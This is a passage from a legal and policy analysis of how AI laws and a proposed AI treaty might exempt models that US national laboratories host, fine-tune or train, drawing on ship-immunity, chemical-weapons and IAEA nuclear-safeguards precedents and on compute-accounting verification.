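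The act exempts the Empire AI Consortium, a state-backed group that gives universities access to a shared supercomputer, and accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The exemptions do not mention federal laboratories or their contractors. A court might conclude that the legislature left them out deliberately, since it exempted other research bodies, or that it never considered them.

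Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York took this threshold from California and also cut its maximum penalties, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation. The threshold suits a company with customers better than it suits a laboratory contractor. A contractor may earn tens of millions of dollars in fees while spending billions in federal money, and the act does not specify which amount counts as revenue.

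The federal government is probably not a frontier developer under California's Senate Bill 53. The act does not define "person", but California courts normally assume that such a general word excludes government bodies when including them would interfere with their sovereign powers. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had limited the word to nongovernmental bodies, much as New York now does. One could argue that California dropped the limit on purpose, and SB 53 does instruct courts to interpret it liberally.

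In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that private operators of charter schools could be sued as "persons" under the state's law on false claims for public money, but that school districts could not. The operators counted as persons even though their schools received public money and belonged to the public school system. A company that runs a national laboratory is in a similar position, so it may well count as a "person" too.

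The contractor would have a second defence under federal law. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the US Supreme Court recognised that states generally cannot regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress has clearly allowed such regulation. California might therefore be unable to regulate Livermore even though the statute does not exempt the laboratory. A treaty would not automatically include this protection, because the protection comes from the US Constitution's limits on the states.

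Both statutes also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, the kind of danger developers have to plan for. This clause, too, leaves open whether a contractor's activity counts as the government's.

California has a separate rule for companies that sell to the government. According to the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal entity. Suppose the act required a company to publish a new model's intended uses, but a federal contract required it to keep one of them secret. The company could leave out that use but would still have to publish the rest. Applying this rule to a model on a laboratory's machine would require someone to read the contract,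 but not to decide who had developed the model.

### Government ships

Shipping treaties defined government property long before AI. Article 236 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts certain vessels from its rules on protecting the marine environment. The exemption covers warships, naval auxiliaries, and other vessels "owned or operated by a State" and used, "for the time being, only on government non-commercial service". Article 3(3) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has almost the same wording.

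The requirement of non-commercial service dates from a time when governments ran merchant fleets. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held that the *Pesaro*, a ship the Italian government owned and operated, was immune from a lawsuit over artificial silk it had carried to New York. The ship was immune because it belonged to a foreign state, even though it did the same work as a private freighter. Private shipowners, who could be sued over lost cargo, had to compete with governments that could not. The same year, a group of mostly European countries agreed in Brussels to treat state-owned merchant ships like private ones and to keep immunity for ships in government, non-commercial service.

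In an AI treaty, the same requirement would prevent a company from exempting its model by transferring title to DOE for one dollar, because the model would still be earning money from the public.

"For the time being" means that a ship's status can change. A supply ship that carries naval stores one month and commercial cargo the next is exempt only in the first month. Under a similar rule for AI, a model's status would depend on its current use, regardless of its origins. The rule would be simple to apply to a copy that never leaves a classified machine, but harder to apply to a model that serves weapons designers and paying customers from the same data centre.

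Both treaties still require a state to ensure that its exempt ships act consistently with the rules "so far as is reasonable and practicable", by measures that do not impair the ships' operations. Congress went further in 1987 and required US government ships, after a period to adapt, to follow MARPOL's restrictions on dumping rubbish. An AI treaty could likewise exempt a laboratory from foreign inspection while requiring its government to apply equivalent safety measures.

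### Ships with contractor crews

The ships that most resemble the national laboratories are those of the US Navy's Military Sealift Command, which uses civilian crews on its supply, survey and surveillance ships, among others. On some ships, the crew members are federal employees. On others, the Navy owns the ship, and a contractor operates it and hires the crew.

The United States claims full sovereign immunity abroad for the ships it owns in this fleet, whoever employs the crew. This fits the treaty phrase "owned or operated", which requires only one of the two, so government title is enough even if the contractor is considered the operator. For privately owned ships that it charters, the United States normally claims only freedom from arrest and foreign taxes, according to the Navy's legal handbook.

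The treaty's definition of a warship supports this reading. Article 29 requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under armed forces discipline. The drafters could have required government personnel on other state ships too, but they did not. If an AI treaty used the wording for these other ships, its exemption would therefore probably not depend on who employs the staff at Los Alamos.

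US courts have had to decide who is responsible when someone is hurt on a government-owned ship managed by a private company. In *Cosmopolitan Shipping v. McAllister* (1949), an engineer who had caught polio sued the company that managed his ship under a wartime contract. The Supreme Court held that his employer was the United States. The contract made the ship's master a government employee with full control of the vessel, and the company mainly handled business on shore.

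Congress later limited claimants in many such cases to suing the United States, even when the government's agent was at fault. In *Dearborn v. Mar Ship Operations* (1997), a federal appeals court treated a company that operated a Navy ship as such an agent, so an injured sailor had to sue the government rather than the company.

The ship and laboratory arrangements both combine federal property with a private workforce, but they assign responsibility for the workers in nearly opposite ways. Congress wrote a special rule for ships, and the wartime contract put the crew under a federal master. At a laboratory, the contractor employs the scientists and can owe them damages itself. The ship cases are therefore good evidence that a government can accept a contractor's work as its own, but weak evidence that it has done so at Los Alamos.

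It is also unclear whether the ship corresponds to the supercomputer, which the government owns, or to the weights running on it, which a company may own. A navy's exemption covers the whole vessel, regardless of who holds the patents on its engine. An AI treaty that exempted computing facilities in the same way would exempt every model inside them. Who owned the facilities would not matter if the treaty exempted models instead.

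### Drafts that include governments

Some proposals for an AI treaty would bind governments as firmly as companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers AI far more capable than humans an extinction risk. Each country would agree not to carry out training runs above 10^24 operations and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10^23 operations.

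The draft's central prohibition applies to public and private projects alike. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, a government's good intentions would not make its model safe, and exempting state projects would leave the main danger in place. The draft does aim to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, based on what the AI does rather than who built it.

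*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, also aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It describes itself as illustrative, disclaims expertise in international law, and anticipates that governments would divide its contents among several treaties. Neither draft is evidence of what governments would accept. A country with a nuclear arsenal might refuse to sign anything that let foreigners examine its weapons laboratories.

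The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the United States joined in 1997, is a precedent for including governments anyway. It forbids states themselves to develop chemical weapons and requires them to impose the same ban on people under their jurisdiction. It permits work with toxic chemicals for certain purposes, including medicine and protection against chemical attack, and it allows a state to shield unrelated secrets during an inspection. Governments are the most likely makers of chemical weapons, so exempting them would have defeated the treaty's purpose. MARPOL could exempt navies because merchant ships do most of the shipping.

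### What the clauses test

The table groups the exemption clauses by the fact that decides whether a rule applies. Its third column lists what someone would have to find out about a national laboratory.

| Test | Clauses | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the actor | New York's definition of a person; probably California's | Whether a nongovernmental organisation trained the model |
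| Acting on another's behalf | Council of Europe treaty, article 3(1); US budget office memoranda | Whether the contractor did this work for DOE |
| Purpose | Council of Europe treaty, articles 3(2) and 3(4); EU AI Act, article 2(3) | What the system is for, and whether it has other uses |
| Title or operation, combined with purpose | Law of the Sea, article 236; MARPOL, article 3(3) | Whether the government owns or operates it, and whether its present service is solely governmental and non-commercial |
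| Conflict with a contract | California's SB 53, section 5(d) | Whether a federal contract forbids what the state requires |
| The activity itself | MIRI's draft | How much computation the training used |

None of these clauses defines a government system by ownership alone or by operation alone. Only the two state laws depend mainly on who trained the model. Most of the others depend on how people are using the model now, which is usually easier to establish than how it acquired its abilities.

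The budget office memoranda cover AI developed for an agency, but they do so to extend the government's duties. A drafter who wanted to exempt "government-developed" models would therefore find little established wording to copy. New York's definition would leave it unclear whether contractors are covered. Adding "or private actors acting on their behalf" from the Council of Europe treaty would cover them, but it could also cover a company that trained a model at its own offices under a DOE contract.

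A drafter widens an exemption by joining its tests with "or" and narrows it by joining them with "and". The ship clauses do both. The state must own or operate the ship, and the ship must be on non-commercial service. A clause for models that a government "owns, develops or operates" does not also require non-commercial use. Any one of the three verbs would be enough to exempt a model, even one that a company was selling to the public.

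## Six laboratory models tested against the exemptions

A company that wanted such a clause to cover a model retrained at a national laboratory would rely on the verb "develops". Its argument would run:

1. A national laboratory is part of the government.
2. The government develops whatever people develop at a national laboratory.
3. Adapting a model is a way of developing it.
4. Therefore the government has developed any company model that a national laboratory has adapted, and the model is exempt.

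### The argument, premise by premise

The Supreme Court's tax and injury cases count against the first premise, because they treat contractors as separate from the government even when federal money pays for everything they do. Other parts of American law differ. For example, the rules on international nuclear inspections in the Code of Federal Regulations define a site as a "United States Government location" if an agency owns it and a contractor operates it for the agency. They exclude government property that a private organisation leases and can use for purposes it chooses. Los Alamos is governmental by this standard, because DOE decides what the laboratory is for, and a drafter could copy the definition into an AI treaty. But the definition applies only to places, so someone could accept that Los Alamos is a government place and still deny that Triad's engineers are the government.

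The second premise is false of visitors. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal for two AI supercomputers*, which cites Reuters, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee will host two new supercomputers, companies will pay for the hardware and software, and both sides will share the computing power. If the chip company AMD used its share to train a model, AMD's staff would do all the development inside a national laboratory. A defender can narrow the premise to what laboratory staff develop on DOE's orders. That version is much harder to attack, but under it, training a model on a laboratory's machine doesn't show that the model is exempt. Anyone claiming the exemption has to show who did the training and for whom.

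The European one-third criterion counts against the third premise. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and fine-tuning on laboratory documents would fall far below the threshold. However, the Commission set the threshold high partly to support innovation, by sparing businesses a provider's full duties when they fine-tune a model, so it is weak evidence about who gave a model a dangerous ability. If the altered model can answer questions about warheads that the original could not, somebody at the laboratory developed that ability.

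Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises establish only that the government developed the changes to the model it received. To reach the conclusion, the company also has to argue that the laboratory's work on part of the model counts as developing all of it.

The company could answer that a rule has to treat the working model as one thing, because nobody can run the laboratory's additions without the original weights. This is a fair point, but it equally supports the opposite result, that the company's much larger part brings the laboratory's part under the treaty. The argument is weakest here, and a better definition of "laboratory" or "adaptation" would not fix it.

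### Five tests and six models

A drafter who gave up on "develops" would have other tests to choose from. The table applies five of them to six models, on the assumption that a laboratory contractor's staff count as the government:

- Title: whether the government owns the weights.
- Operator: whether the government runs the model.
- Share of development: whether the government did more than a third of the training, measured in computation.
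- Control: whether the government can decide who uses the model, change it and stop it without asking the company.
- Purpose: whether the model now does only government, non-commercial work.

| Model | Status | Title | Operator | Share | Control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company model, hosted unchanged | Documented (o3 on Venado) | No | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| 2. The same model with retrieval over classified records | Partly documented (Terrier) | No | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
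| 3. The same model, fine-tuned on weapons data | Hypothetical | Depends on the contract | Yes | No | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| 4. Public product with a filter built with government help | Documented (Claude) | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Model that laboratory staff train from scratch | Documented only at small scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until release |
| 6. Company model that company staff train on a laboratory machine | Hypothetical for a frontier model | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

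The entry for o3 on Venado says "mostly" because the terms of the agreement are unpublished and may give OpenAI a say over some uses or forbid fine-tuning. The "no" under title is also an inference, based on the fact that OpenAI has never suggested that it sold its rights in o3.

Los Alamos has built a system that retrieves secret records. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on the laboratory's classified network that searches more than two million documents, including some from the closed Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of most American nuclear weapons. Language models summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Terrier's manager estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the collection by hand. Bartman does not name the models, so it is unclear whether Terrier uses a company's frontier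 model. Either way, as with the fusion system MADA, the laboratory developed the system but not the model.

Fine-tuning a company's closed model on weapons data remains hypothetical, though the NNSA clearly wants to train some models on classified data. Si Hammond, who directs its advanced computing programme, said the agency would need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain" models on classified datasets. Sandia Lab News quoted him in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, an article about Chandler, a prototype language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained together.

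The three laboratories used federated learning, which let them train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own documents. The laboratories then exchange weights, and the software averages them into a single model that starts the next round. Because the weights leave each laboratory, the researchers still want to ensure that the model does not memorise its training documents.

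Chandler is the most interesting candidate for a government-developed language model, since the NNSA paid for it and laboratory staff led by Sandia trained it. But it may belong with the adapted models, because Sandia Lab News does not say whether the team started from scratch. The article also does not say whether the pilot used classified data. Three different companies run the three laboratories, so it is hard to name the contractor responsible for the model. In European practice, when several bodies build a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium, according to the law firm Freshfields. By analogy, Chandler's provider would be Sandia's operator or all three laboratories jointly.

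A much smaller model is a clearer example of a laboratory's own work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes this model, which has 3 billion parameters and predicts how materials break. Staff trained it on simulations of five materials, including steel, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive, and the results are relevant to both weapons design and drilling for energy. The model passes every test in the table, but it is far too small and specialised for a treaty on frontier AI to cover.

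Claude fails all five tests despite the NNSA's work on its nuclear classifier, because Anthropic owns, trains and runs the product and sells it to the public. If a company trained a model on a laboratory machine, the only doubt would be who operated it, since laboratory staff would keep the computer running while company staff ran the training. A clause that exempted models "operated at a government facility" might unintentionally cover that run.

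### Where the tests divide

The hard cases are the three versions of a company's model on a classified machine. The operator and purpose tests would exempt all three, but the share-of-development test would exempt none. Who holds legal title to them depends on documents the public has not seen.

Training on weapons data therefore matters less than one would expect. It changes the table only under title, where a contract might now favour the government, and under control, where secrecy may shut the company out. A clause that exempts whatever the government operates for its own purposes covers o3 before anyone retrains it. Ordinary fine-tuning will never be enough if a clause requires a third of the computation. The training would be decisive under a test of particular abilities.

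The results also depend heavily on the assumption about contractors. Without it, the government would not be the operator of any of the four laboratory-run models, and would have done none of the training on the one that laboratory staff built from scratch. It would still hold title to that model, because the management contract gives new data to the United States no matter who produces them.

A clause for models that a government "owns, develops or operates" would exempt the four laboratory-run models if contractors count as part of the government. The ship clause's wording would exempt the same four, because it accepts operation in place of ownership and all four do government work. A clause limited to "develops", with the one-third criterion, would exempt only the model trained from scratch. This third text would leave o3 on Venado under the treaty, though a negotiator could present all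 three as minor variations.

### If the exemption spreads

The treaty can exempt a copy without exempting the original model only if it distinguishes between them. Suppose it exempted "any model that a government has developed or adapted", and a tribunal treated the public o3 and the laboratory's copy as one model. A 150-second fine-tuning run on the machine assumed earlier would then exempt a commercial product from every rule in the treaty.

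Few drafters would intend that result. A less obvious version is more tempting, because a treaty may restrict training as well as finished models. A company could train a model above the limit and then say it always meant to deliver a copy to Los Alamos. If the exemption also covers the original training run, a letter of interest from a laboratory would be enough to permit the training. The company would also keep the weights, which it could sell once the laboratory had its copy.

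The exemption could also benefit companies that later acquire a laboratory's model. A laboratory might train a model without the safety tests that a treaty required of companies, then license it to a company for sale. If the model remained exempt, the company could sell it without the tests its competitors had to pass. Open weights are a harder problem because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it, and DOE plans to publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1.

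Distillation would have a similar effect without transferring the original model's weights, so a rule about transferring weights would not cover it. The laboratory could keep its model on a closed network and release only a large set of the model's answers, which a company could use to train a new model.

### What a state loses without an exemption

If a treaty covered laboratory models like any others, its limits on computation might have little direct effect on the laboratories. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use 0.6% of the 10^23 operations that MIRI's draft treaty allows for further training of an existing model, and Prospero's continued pretraining would have used about 5%. The limit would mainly restrict reinforcement learning, since the assumed machine would reach 10^23 operations in about seven hours.

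A laboratory that depends on companies' models would lose more if the companities had to stop training better ones. An exemption for laboratories would not reduce that loss unless it also covered the companies' own training runs. That gives a government a reason to push for the backward-reaching exemption that would undo the treaty.

The larger drawback is the risk to secrecy. Even if inspectors never queried a weapons model, an adversary could use a list of its scores to learn which problems the laboratory could not yet solve. Requiring approval before each round of training would also slow urgent work, for instance if engineers found an unexpected fault in a deployed weapon. A state would accept these drawbacks without knowing whether its rivals were obeying the same rules at equally secret sites.

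Those are serious reasons to keep inspectors away from weapons data, and they apply equally to a model that the government merely hosts with a classified library attached. They don't justify exempting a company's public product or its original training run.

### Four ways to draft around the problem

The simplest fix is to exempt only the copy that the laboratory has changed. OpenAI's public model would then stay under the treaty whatever the laboratory did to its copy on Venado. But the changed copy would still contain nearly everything the company had put into it, so a trivial change would exempt a complete frontier model, and the government could run it on as many machines as it liked. The rule would also treat unchanged copies more strictly than changed ones, which would give laboratories a reason to fine-tune models for no scientific benefit.

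Ending the exemption on transfer or release addresses the case of a commercial product that skipped its tests. This rule follows the ship clauses, but nobody can take back open weights, while a ship can return to government service after carrying commercial cargo. If the treaty's duties resumed only on the day of publication, it would be too late to fulfill the most important one, which is to test a model before outsiders have it. The exemption would have to end early enough to allow testing, and "transfer" would have to include selling access to the model or supplying its answers to train another.

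A third approach requires a government purpose as well as government ownership. Like the ship clauses, it stops a company from qualifying for the exemption by selling the government title for one dollar. It also excludes o3 on Venado, unless the clause accepts government operation as an alternative to title. The main weakness is that a non-commercial purpose does not make a model safe. A system for designing weapons could meet the condition and be more dangerous than anything on sale.

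The last approach is to count the parent model's training under the company's obligations, whatever a laboratory does afterwards. OpenAI would be responsible for the run that produced o3, and Los Alamos at most for what it added. A company could avoid these obligations by having the government order the model in advance. If a treaty adopted the European rule that attributes contractors' work to the original provider, and treated DOE as that provider, a company could train an enormous model for DOE and have no obligations for it. One remedy is to attribute the run to the company whenever it keeps a copy of the model or any right to sell it.

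The four approaches work better together, since each covers a gap in another. A combined clause might read:

"This treaty does not apply to a copy of a model while a government, or a contractor acting for it, operates that copy solely for non-commercial government purposes. The exemption does not cover training by a private party that keeps a copy of the model or a right to sell it. The exemption ends 90 days before anyone outside the government receives the copy, access to it, or a model trained on its answers."

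The 90-day figure is only an example. Under this clause, the four laboratory-run models would be exempt while they stayed in government service, but the original training of o3 would not be. The treaty would still cover Claude and a company's training run at Oak Ridge. Nobody would need to decide whether fine-tuning counts as development, because the word "developed" does not appear in the clause.

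Under the clause, a laboratory could still train its own model at any scale. Negotiators who mainly feared commercial competition could accept that, but those who thought a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands would need a limit that also applied to governments, perhaps with special inspection rules for secret sites.

### The nuclear precedent for secret sites

Whatever the wording, the relevant facts would be inside a building that foreign inspectors could not freely enter. The United States has already negotiated an exclusion for such buildings with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards use inspections and record checks to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use.

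The arrangement grew out of a dispute about commercial fairness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons, but not states with them, to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* recounts that in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and learn their trade secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. President Johnson responded by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance".

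The resulting agreement took effect in December 1980. Under it, the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible for safeguards, and the IAEA alone chooses among them. Federal agencies assess each candidate for national security significance, and the State Department sends the list to Congress for review before the IAEA receives it, according to *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. The United States can later take a facility off the list. If the IAEA has selected that facility, the treaty text that FAS reproduces requires advance notice except in "exceptional circumstances".

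An Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009, gave the IAEA more information and a right to short-notice visits. The NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* sets out the exclusion, which again covers activities "with direct national security significance" and related locations and information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the US government itself determines when the exclusion applies. If it admits inspectors, it may use "managed access", arranging the visit so that they do not see particular secrets.

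Congress added restrictions in 2006. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* bars declaring or inspecting, under the protocol, any current or former DOE or Defense Department site of direct national security significance. Nothing in the law permits anyone to give the IAEA Restricted Data, and American officials must accompany inspectors at all times. Environmental samples, such as swabs and soil, can reveal what happened in a building, so the president must first determine, among other things, that a proposed sample will not expose activities of direct national security significance.

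### What inspectors have seen in practice

The exclusion has left the IAEA with many facilities to choose from, but it inspects few of them. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* (White-Horton and Lane) reports that the list had around 300 facilities by about 2017, and that the agency had inspected only about 20 since 1981. Cost explains some of this. Early in the negotiations, governments realised that full inspections of every eligible American and British plant would double the IAEA's safeguards budget. In 2024 the agency had one American facility under safeguards, a storage site, compared with two in China and three in France, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual review of nuclear policy (2026).

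The IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states is correspondingly narrow. It covers only nuclear material "in selected facilities" and gives no assurance about what happens elsewhere.

The record is more encouraging for a treaty that must deal with laboratories. The exclusion depends on the activity at each facility, so it does not exempt a whole laboratory. Oak Ridge had four facilities on the list, including a research reactor. In 1993 President Clinton offered to place surplus military material under safeguards, and inspectors later visited storage vaults at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, until 2009. White-Horton and Lane count more than 600 inspections at five DOE facilities from 1994 on, compared with 209 at all American facilities in the 1980s.

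A site that makes parts for nuclear weapons can therefore contain a room that foreigners inspect. An AI treaty could do the same at Los Alamos, keeping Venado closed and opening the laboratory's open-science computers to inspection. It could also borrow a rule from the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. When the government limits access to protect something sensitive, the plant's operator must make a reasonable effort to give inspectors another way to collect the data they need.

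### Why the precedent fits only part of the problem

The American exclusion could be broad because the agreement places no limits on what the United States does with its nuclear material. Other countries knew it had nuclear weapons, and nobody relied on the inspections to stop it from making more. Those countries wanted American companies to bear the same burden of inspection as their own. An AI treaty with a similar aim could have a broad exclusion for weapons laboratories, provided that companies could not move their commercial work into those laboratories.

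If the treaty was meant to prevent certain models from existing at all, the same exclusion would leave out the places where a government would most likely build them. The closer comparison is then a state that has promised not to make nuclear weapons but wants nuclear submarines. Brazil is developing one, and its reactor contains military secrets. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that Brazil is discussing special procedures that would protect the design while still letting the IAEA check that the fuel is not used for weapons.

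Those talks are unfinished, and a similar arrangement for Australia has been controversial. China and Russia want a wide group of governments to discuss the arrangement, while Australia defends the IAEA's authority to negotiate with it directly and in confidence. Egypt warned that the outcome would set a precedent. The first secret laboratory to negotiate its own AI inspection rules would probably face the same complaint.

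### Accounting for a machine's time

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting. They compare the material recorded in a plant's books with what they can measure, and investigate any shortfall. For a supercomputer, the equivalent quantity is operations. The machine assumed in the earlier estimates sustains 4 × 10^18 operations per second in training, so it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. An inspector would need to know how much of the year a hidden training run would take.

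| Hidden training run | Operations | Share of the machine's year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from scratch | 10^26 | 79% |
| New model at MIRI's proposed limit | 10^24 | 0.8% |
| Further training at MIRI's proposed limit | 10^23 | 0.08% |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 0.0005% |

Inspectors who knew the number of chips could rule out the first run if the laboratory proved that ordinary simulations had used the machine for half the year. To rule out the second, they would have to account for more than 99% of the machine's time, and so examine nearly every classified job. They could not realistically find the last run by accounting for the machine's time.

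Observing a laboratory from outside would not reveal what its supercomputer is running. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* reported that in early 2026 the IAEA observed activity at two Iranian enrichment sites but could not confirm its "nature and the purpose" without access. Similarly, a supercomputer's electricity use may show that it is busy, but not whether it is running a weapons simulation or training a model, since either can keep it busy for weeks.

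Inspectors could learn more at the company's offices, where they could test the original model, read the training records and note a digital fingerprint of the weights before delivery. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights file, and changing even one weight changes the code. A cleared official inside the laboratory could later run the same calculation and report whether the hosted copy was unchanged. Foreign inspectors would still have to trust that the official had checked the right file. For a fine-tuned copy, a new fingerprint would show that the weights had changed, but not by how much or on what data.

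This favours an exemption that depends on where a copy is and who can use it. If a government claimed to have developed most of a secret model, others could not test the claim. It is also hard for outsiders to verify that a model never leaves government service, but a breach may leave evidence where inspectors can look, such as a company's servers, its sales contracts or a product with abilities that its declared training does not explain.
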